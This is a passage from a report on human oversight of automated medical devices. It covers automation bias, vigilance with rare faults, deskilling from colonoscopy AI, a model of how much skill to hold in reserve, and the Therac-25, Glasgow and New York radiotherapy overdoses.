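The unsafe doses in the study were easier to catch because they were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, and they had just chosen a dose themselves, which they could compare with the AI's. Still, the study shows that experienced clinicians don't simply accept whatever appears on a screen.

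*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such differences may depend on who was tested and how realistic the task was. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. All four that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. The mammography experiments are exceptions, because wrong advice badly misled radiologists even when they were reading mammograms. Realistic tasks probably reduce automation bias, but they don't remove it.

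### From advice to a device that acts

These studies apply most directly to devices that wait for approval. The outlines that Ethos proposes for an oncologist to review, for example, are a form of advice. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026), examined this step in patients with bladder cancer. The accuracy of the physicians' corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's original outlines. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, though difficult anatomy could also cause the software and the physician to make mistakes in the same places.

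Physicists who review finished plans show less sign of the problem. They caught about the same share of planted errors in automated plans as in ordinary mock charts. The tests used different errors, so a modest decline is still possible, but a fall to 40%, as in the break-even example, would probably have been noticeable.

Studies of advice may overestimate how often staff would notice the wrong treatment from a device that acts without waiting for approval. The doctors in the sepsis study had to say whether they would stop each dose, but a nurse near a closed-loop device has to think of checking without being asked, often while busy with another patient. Most of the image-reading experiments also gave people a single task, and the flight-simulator results suggest that people monitor worse when they have several.

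They could also underestimate it. A running device may sound an alarm, and a patient may complain of pain or look unwell, but a mammogram with a wrong label comes with no such warning. Few experiments have tested staff in live conditions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that nobody has yet deliberately given sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, incorrect AI suggestions while they scan a patient.

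### When faults are rare

In all these experiments, the machine failed far more often than a treatment device should. A quarter of the mammography ratings and a third of the sepsis recommendations were wrong. Suppose a radiotherapy machine has one fault in every 10,000 sessions, and a therapist runs 20 sessions a day. The therapist will meet a fault about once every 500 working days, or roughly once every two years. If faults occur at random, 61% of therapists will go a whole year without one, and 37% will go two years.

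A therapist who detects 40% of faults would catch one about every five years. For almost all of that time, careful and careless therapists get the same feedback, because the treatment goes well either way. Therapists therefore learn very little from experience about whether their checking works, but they do learn that it is rarely necessary.

When faults are rare, false alarms also become a bigger problem. If therapists stopped sessions at the rates in the sepsis study, they would interrupt about 2,900 good sessions in every 10,000 and usually catch the one bad session. No department could work like that, so therapists would soon demand stronger evidence before stopping the machine, and would then miss some faults that a more suspicious colleague would catch.

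People also seem more likely to miss objects they are searching for when those objects are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A fault that occurs in one session out of 10,000 is a hundred times rarer than the tools in the 1% condition. The experiment does not show how much further detection would fall at that rate, but it gives little reason to expect detection rates from tests with planted errors to hold in routine work.

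Monitoring becomes harder still the longer it goes on. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and a little over 25% in the second, with little change after that. A similar decline occurred in a driving simulator, where people monitoring a partly automated car for 40 minutes became worse at noticing hazards as the drive went on. They also reported a high workload and stress, so watching a machine can be tiring even when there is little to do.

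Radiotherapy sessions are much shorter than these tests, and therapists move around and talk to patients between sessions, which probably protects them from some of the decline. A dialysis nurse who supervises several machines through treatments lasting hours is more like Mackworth's observers, but has alarms to help. The rarity of faults affects both therapists and nurses, because breaks restore alertness without making faults more frequent.

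### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Accident investigators sometimes list complacency as a cause. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argue that the word labels the error without explaining it. If an investigator blames complacency when a therapist misses a wrong plan, and the only evidence of complacency is the miss itself, the investigator has described the same event twice. The explanation is also impossible to disprove, because any missed fault would count in its favour.

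Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, object for a different reason. They argue that operators are complacent only if they check less often than is ideal. For a very reliable machine, the ideal may be to check rarely, because the operator's attention is more useful elsewhere. An operator who follows the ideal schedule will still miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

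In the radiotherapy example, suppose a check takes one minute per session and catches 60% of faults. If one session in 10,000 has a fault, staff spend about 280 hours checking for every fault they catch. That is a poor use of time if the fault is a missing signature, but may be well worth it if the fault is a large overdose. The ideal rate of checking therefore depends on how much harm the fault does and on whose interests count, since the therapist does the checking but a missed fault harms the patient.

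How often a machine needs checking also depends on how long its faults last. A therapist who checks every tenth session will find a persistent fault, such as a miscalibrated beam, within ten sessions if the check can detect it, but will miss nine out of ten faults that affect only a single session.

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the three concepts in the title against Dekker and Hollnagel. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers can measure such concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. Their argument extends to complacency, which researchers often link to excessive trust. Eye tracking can measure complacency in this way, because it can show that someone has stopped looking before anything goes wrong.

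This answers the charge of circularity when such measurements exist. The 1993 experiment also did more than label the behaviour, since changing the machine's pattern of reliability changed how many failures people caught. But neither answers Moray and Inagaki's objection, because volunteers who looked less at a reliable routine may have divided their attention sensibly among their tasks, a possibility that Merritt and colleagues acknowledge. Accident reports seldom have eye-tracking data or an agreed ideal rate of checking, so the word "complacency" adds little to most of them.

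Researchers have also tried to measure whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues gave a new questionnaire to 475 people online and asked how often they would monitor automation in several imagined situations. People with a more relaxed attitude to monitoring said they would check less often (a correlation of −0.42). Attitude scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people said they would do, and the study did not observe what they did in practice, so a hospital could not use such a test to select staff who would keep checking.

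The three positions have different implications for blame. On Dekker and Hollnagel's view, an investigator who writes "complacency" has stopped too early, and should find out what the therapist could see and what else needed attention at the time. On Moray and Inagaki's view, a hospital can fault a therapist for checking too little only if it can say how much checking would have been enough. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would let the investigator use the concept of complacency, but the research behind it gives little support for punishing individuals. If workload and a steadily reliable machine make both experts and novices check less, a replacement in the same job will probably check less too.

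## Do staff lose the skill to take over?

When a machine fails, someone must do its work by hand or at least judge what it has already done. Staff may be unable to do this because their skill has faded, because the machine was always there and they never learned the skill, or because they are skilled but have not followed what the machine was doing. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also distinguish an expert whose competence has deteriorated from one who has lost track of the current situation. Practice can restore a faded skill, but a new therapist who has only supervised the software needs training from scratch. A competent physicist called to a treatment that has already gone wrong may need only time and information.

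### Skills without practice

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task and then stopped practising it. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started out average would then score below about 92% of the original group. People lost cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical skills.

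Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern among airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

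The study tested the pilots only once, so some of them may never have been good at the thinking tasks. Hand-flying skills can also fade without practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did.

If radiotherapy follows the same pattern, a therapist who returns to manual work will probably still be able to position a patient but may be slower to notice that the numbers in a plan are inconsistent. That would be a problem because the therapist would look competent to colleagues and to a supervisor who watches only the physical part of the job.

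### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One main purpose is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

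The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

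This measure differs from a detection rate as defined for safety barriers because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. A fall could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the figure, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment may not have accounted for other differences.

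Workload is another possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload probably grew by less, since this count leaves out the screening examinations they no longer had to do. They may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

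Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two centres with the highest initial figures fell furthest, as expected if they had started with an unusually good few months. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. In the study's defence, The Hospitalist quotes the reply that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". The figures fell at all four centres, which is hard to explain by good luck at two of them.

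Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, one might expect AI to make up for it. The lower rate suggests that something else also changed, such as the patients or the pace of work, although chance could account for this difference too.

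Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same figures that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and only three months had passed. The paper argues that the skill of such experienced doctors would hardly change in so short a time. It uses this argument to rule out an ordinary drift in performance, but the argument applies equally to skill loss from lack of practice. The paper's explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and it cites an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. This would be a change of habit in doctors who still have the skill.

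van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and on deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay the same at about 0.06 per examination, which fits this reading. But the study did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall, and advanced adenomas were too rare for it to rule out a modest decline. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

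### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study. It does not include a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which found no lasting loss of skill. In that trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

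| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end, five more often and two about as often.

Among experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, below that range. The Norwegian data are therefore consistent with a small loss, but not one as large as the Polish study reported, at least for polyps of this size.

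The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored the AI, in which case it couldn't have weakened their skill.

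Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect might therefore be real but temporary. That would be somewhat reassuring to a hospital that planned to stop using a device, but less reassuring to one worried about a sudden breakdown. Staff whose software suddenly fails still have habits adapted to it, as the Polish doctors did on days without AI.

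A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their performance without AI did not decline. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in examinations without AI, with invasive cancers found at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients may also have differed. Still, using AI may make doctors less likely to find serious growths even if they have lost no skill.

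None of these studies tested people who operate treatment devices, so any estimate for radiation therapists or dialysis nurses is an extrapolation. Among treatment tasks, reviewing automated outlines is probably the closest to colonoscopy with AI, since both involve searching an image that software has already marked. But doctors using AI in colonoscopy still practise the physical examination, while an oncologist whose software draws every outline may stop drawing altogether. That could cause more loss of skill than the Polish or Norwegian doctors experienced.

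### Skills that staff never learn

Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned from manual work, which their successors will not have. Ong and colleagues call the failure to develop such skills "never skilling", and use "mis-skilling" for when people learn the wrong thing. They recall a senior pilot who called colleagues "children of the magenta line" because they depended on the automated route line on their displays.

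*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes how this could happen to a trainee surgeon. Traditionally, the trainee studies the images of a complex fracture, proposes a plan and defends it against a senior surgeon's questions. If software supplies the classification and the plan at once, the trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce one. The trainee also lacks the years of cases that an experienced surgeon can compare the software's answer with.

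This argument is based on how people learn, and the evidence for it is thin. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same argument about software that carries out tasks for a user, and note that people need solid knowledge of a task before they can take it over. Gan and Gan cite an experiment in which the effect of AI assistance on how well people learned a programming library depended on how they used the assistance. The Norwegian trial found no harm to its less experienced doctors, but each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and none had learned with AI from the first day.

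Vaishya and Vaish accept that AI can also teach, by giving feedback and pointing out findings that a trainee overlooked. How much the trainee learns probably depends a great deal on the order of work. A trainee dosimetrist gets immediate correction by planning a case and then comparing it with the software's plan, but gets practice only in approving plans if the software's version comes first.

Hospitals also find it harder to notice that new staff never learned a skill than that experienced staff have lost one. A department can compare an experienced therapist's work with the same therapist's work five years earlier, but it has no earlier record for a newcomer. Senior staff can cover for the gap while they remain, so the problem may appear only when they retire, long after the hospital bought the machine.

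### Taking over without having followed the treatment

People who have kept their skills can still take over badly if they don't understand the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. Some had full automation, and others kept part of the decision for themselves. Full automation reduced people's understanding of the situation more than partial automation did, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide when the system failed.

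The experiment was too short for skills to fade from disuse, so the delay more likely came from following the task passively. This supports arrangements like the one at the Ethos clinic, where an oncologist reviews outlines and chooses a plan. It is less reassuring about closed-loop devices. If an insulin system fails at night, the wearer needs to know how much insulin it recently delivered to choose a safe dose, but may have been asleep while it was delivered.

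In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The researchers later called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The losses seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. For a drug pump, that is roughly the difference between warning a nurse about a dose and choosing the dose.

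Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed whether this applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear when licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to trained professionals who run a complex plant.

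Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also objected to how it measured the operators' understanding, and said that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect.

The reply weakens the nuclear result but does not show that the effect occurs in control rooms. Treatment staff are more like the nuclear operators than like typical laboratory volunteers, since they have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult. A hospital therefore can't estimate the size of its own risk from the 18 experiments. It also can't treat one disputed study as proof that its professionals are safe from the effect, particularly if it plans to remove those colleagues.

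### Why a better checker can leave less skill in reserve

Gan and Gan describe how an organisation might have sensible reasons to deliberately let staff skill decline, rather than lose it as a side effect of automation. In their economic model, staff and an automated checker look for the same errors. Skill costs money to maintain, and some of it is lost in each period without practice or training. The organisation chooses how much skill to maintain, knowing that the checker will sometimes be unavailable.

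The model adds up three amounts of evidence: 0.25 for what people can see without special training, *K* for their specialised skill, and *C* for the checker. If staff wrongly object to 5% of sound cases, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *C*) − 1.645),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. When the checker fails, *C* becomes zero.

More evidence always helps, but when there is already plenty, a little more makes hardly any difference. If an organisation raises its skill from 0.48 to 5.12, the share of errors caught rises from 53% to 87% with the weakest checker in the paper's example (*C* = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strongest (*C* = 16). If the checker failed, the same increase in skill would raise the share from 21.5% to 75.0%. But failures are uncommon, so an organisation with an excellent checker may reasonably decide that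 the extra skill is not worth acquiring.

The table shows what an organisation would choose with each of three different checkers, and what would happen if the checker failed after working well for a long time. The figures illustrate the model and were not measured in any real organisation.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
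|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm that errors cause. Over a long run of good and bad periods, an organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that paid for only part of the harm would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, one that paid for 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, compared with 50% for one that paid for all of it.

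An organisation could also require a minimum level of skill, whatever the average. In the example, requiring staff always to be able to catch at least half of errors on their own would not raise costs with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it would raise costs by about 15%. Staff could also become more suspicious during a failure. If they accepted false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the organisation with the strongest checker would initially catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. A radiotherapy department that did this would postpone more treatments that were in fact fine.

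The conclusion depends on the assumption that skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation that uses one might keep more skill. The model also covers only failures that staff recognise. If a checker fails without staff noticing, they don't know that they need their reserve of skill, so automation bias and complacency also matter.

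Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism. The Polish colonoscopy study does not test it, because the centres had not chosen to cut back on skill. A test would have to follow teams long enough to see whether a better checker led managers to reduce practice, and whether unaided performance then fell.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a device became unavailable, a hospital could retrain its staff, but the training would take time to have an effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this delay with an example in which safe work requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first takes effect four periods after the failure. The staff must then make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have.

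| Decision after the failure | Skill if staff start at 1 | Skill if staff start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who start with exactly enough skill fall short from the second decision onwards. To have enough at the fourth, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times the skill required, because their skill falls by 10% three times between the first decision and the fourth.

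In general, staff must start with a skill level equal to the requirement divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1, where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training takes effect. If staff lost 20% per period instead of 10%, they would need to start at 1.95. If they lost 10% but training took eight periods, they would need to start at 2.09. Faster training can therefore reduce the reserve of skill that staff need.

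The length of a period and the 10% loss are hypothetical. The result also measures people's ability to detect a particular error, so a department could not reach it simply by employing 37% more therapists. The example assumes that skill keeps fading during the failure, but staff who have to work by hand get practice, which would reduce the reserve needed. Trainees due to qualify soon, or experts from another hospital, would also reduce it.

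The reserve of skill can be small or even zero if treatment can safely wait. A radiotherapy department can postpone its patients if its planning software fails for a day, but not for the many weeks it would take to retrain its planners. A patient on life support cannot wait at all, so the staff beside the machine need all the required skill the moment it fails.

To use the formula, a hospital would have to measure how fast its own staff lose skill, which is difficult. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show whether the intermediate organisation in their example was far below the skill needed to catch 90% of errors. The same test could not reliably detect the skill lost in a single period. To detect that loss, a hospital would need more cases, longer gaps between tests or combined results from several people. Otherwise, a gradual decline could look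 like ordinary variation between tests.

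## How did automated radiotherapy injure patients while staff were present?

In accidents, several human weaknesses, such as inattention and lost skill, combine with faults in the machine, whereas experiments usually examine one weakness at a time. Three of the best-documented cases in radiotherapy involved the Therac-25 treatment machine in the 1980s, a New York hospital in 2005 and a Glasgow hospital in 2006. In each case, trained staff were operating the machine, and staff eventually found the fault. The doses below are in grays (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. An ordinary session delivers about 2 Gy.

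### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Only eleven of the machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to produce X-rays that a filter then evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could severely burn a patient in under a second.

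An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate electronic circuits that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe, whatever the computer did. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy as 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

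In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for his ninth session. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time the part of the program that controlled the turntable registered the correction, but the part that controlled the beam did not. The screen showed the settings as verified, and she started treatment with the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons.

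The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The display also indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 monitor units (a measure of the machine's output) that the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second burst hit his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know that something was wrong until he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that a small area of his body had received 165 to 250 Gy instead of the prescribed 1.8 Gy. He died five months later.

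The operator had reasons to press the key. Stops were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. According to Leveson and Turner, an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. Habit probably explains why the Tyler operator acted so fast, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so even an operator who stopped to study the display would have concluded that the patient needed more radiation.

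Patients noticed problems that the display did not show. In the first accident, in Georgia, a woman told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers said it could not. In Yakima, Washington, staff investigating a striped burn even X-rayed the patient's heating pad. AECL wrote to them that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury. The staff had also read the company's claim that its latest modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

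AECL made those changes after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, where the operator had restarted the machine four times because the display read "no dose". Canada's radiation regulator then asked the company to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. The change the regulator requested would probably have prevented the second burst that hit the Tyler patient, but not the first.

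The Tyler machine overdosed another man three weeks later, and he died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to recreate what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator would. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster.

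The programming error that killed patients in Tyler was also present in the Therac-20, but that machine's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on. The error was only a nuisance at the University of Chicago, where fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine, because they edited the settings in unusual ways.

### Glasgow: a correct number in the wrong place

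In January 2006, the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow treated Lisa Norris, aged 15, for a brain tumour. She received 58% more radiation than intended to her brain and spine. She died that October, and the government inspector who investigated the overdose attributed her death to the tumour.

The centre had upgraded its data-management software in 2005. Before the upgrade, planners calculated the monitor units that would deliver 1 Gy, and a colleague multiplied that number by the dose for each session. Afterwards, the software could transfer the monitor units for the actual dose, so most treatments no longer needed the multiplication. The centre kept the old method for highly complex plans, including Norris's.

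Her planner entered the monitor units for the actual dose on a form meant for the monitor units for 1 Gy. A colleague then multiplied them by the dose per session, as the old procedure required. According to an article on Science 2.0, the machine delivered 91 monitor units instead of 54 in each of 19 sessions. That is 69% too much per session. The official figure of 58% is lower, probably because it compares the total delivered with the total planned for the full course, which staff stopped early.

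Accounts differ on the cause. Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* quotes the official report, which named a single wrong entry on the planning form as the principal cause. *Lisa Norris' Death by Software Changes*, an independent essay, blames the change in data transfer and questions whether the hospital understood that it had to test people and software together. These explanations are compatible because the software transferred a correct number, but the upgrade had created two kinds of number that looked alike, and only one needed multiplying.

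The official investigation, *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (Johnson, 2006), identified an inexperienced staff member and gaps in supervision as contributing factors. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, the Royal College of Radiologists' review of UK radiotherapy errors, describes an anonymous case that matches this one. It lists inadequate staffing and skills, a lack of training, out-of-date instructions and unclear accountability. Some staff did not know that the method had changed for most treatments but not for the type this patient received.

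Senior staff checked the work but missed the error, perhaps partly because of how the process was designed. The 54 on the form was the right number of monitor units for the treatment, so it would have matched the plan, and the multiplication was done correctly. To find the error, a checker had to know which kind of number belonged on the form. The machine's settings would also have matched the completed form in any later check. This was a common-cause failure, since every later comparison relied on the same entry.

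According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), staff discovered the overdose when a checker noticed the same mistake in another patient's plan. Measuring the dose at Norris's first session would probably have revealed the problem much earlier, because the measurement would not have depended on the form.

### New York: a test run two days late

In March 2005, St. Vincent's Hospital in New York was treating Scott Jerome-Parks for cancer at the base of his tongue. His treatment used intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which thin metal leaves move across the beam to shape it and vary its strength. Software calculates the dose and the leaf movements, and a machine delivers the treatment.

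According to the IAEA, staff tested the plan on the machine before treatment began, and the first four sessions went as planned. The oncologist then asked for a different dose distribution. On 14 March, a planner finished the new version and tried to save it, but the software reported an error and appeared to freeze. When the planner forced it to close, the database kept the intended pattern of radiation but not the instructions for the leaves.

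Someone then opened the incomplete plan on another computer and recalculated the dose. The calculation did not need the leaf instructions, so the dose on screen looked normal. A physician approved the plan. The clinic's procedures also called for a second physicist to review the plan and for a test on the treatment machine, but staff did neither before treating the patient that afternoon.

The leaves stayed open for three sessions in a row. Each time, the therapists' console would have shown that the leaves were not shaping the beam, but nobody stopped the treatment. Staff did not run the test until after the third session, on 16 March. It showed the open leaves, and a repeat test gave the same result. Jerome-Parks had received about 13 Gy per session, or 39 Gy in total, and later died of his injuries.

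ProPublica's *Opportunities for radiation errors increase with technological advances*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that government investigators blamed both the software and the hospital, either of which could have prevented the overdose. The software let a plan that required moving leaves reach the machine without instructions to move them. The hospital had a test that could detect this error but did not run it until the patient had been treated three times.

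*Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009), a report by the International Commission on Radiological Protection, warns that a crash while software is processing or transferring data can do damage that ordinary backups do not repair, and recommends checking the data after every crash. It adds that for some advanced treatments, a trial delivery to a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient, may be the only major safety barrier.

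### How the checks disappeared

The table sorts the failures in each accident by the three ways in which automation can remove a check.

| Accident | Step removed | Less careful checking | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software replaced hardware interlocks | Operators routinely restarted after a pause | The display showed too little dose, and the error code had no explanation |
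| Glasgow | The upgrade removed the multiplication for most patients, but not for Norris | Senior staff missed the entry, perhaps for lack of knowledge | The planner was inexperienced and the instructions were out of date |
| New York | None, though staff postponed the machine test | Nobody acted on what the console showed | The recalculated dose looked normal |

AECL removed a technical barrier between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 designs without reducing the number of staff. A hospital comparing the two machines by staffing alone would therefore have seen no difference. The operator could not replace the lost protection because she could not see or measure the beam.

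In all three accidents, staff lacked the information or knowledge to recognise the error. The clearest lapse in attention was in New York, where the screen showed that the leaves were open. The machine's earlier reliability may have contributed, but the accounts do not establish where the therapists were looking or what else they had to do.

More staff would have helped in some places more than others. A second operator at the Tyler console would have seen the same low reading as the first. In New York, another therapist watching the leaves or another physicist with time to run the test might have prevented all three overdoses. In Glasgow, a third check would have added little unless the checker understood the exception to the new procedure.

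### What accident reports can establish

Investigators can be most confident about physical causes, because they can test them. Hager reproduced Malfunction 54 at will and measured the dose. The Chicago machine had the same error but harmed nobody with its interlocks in place, which is close to a controlled comparison. When staff in New York ran the plan again, the leaves stayed open again. These results show what the machines did, and the Chicago result also shows that interlocks would have kept the error from causing harm.

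Why people did not notice is harder to establish. Much of the Therac-25 evidence comes from testimony in lawsuits, where witnesses and companies had something to lose. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete. She and Turner inferred much of that information from letters. They also warn against attributing an accident to a single cause, which is a reason to be cautious about both "operator error" and "software error" as explanations.

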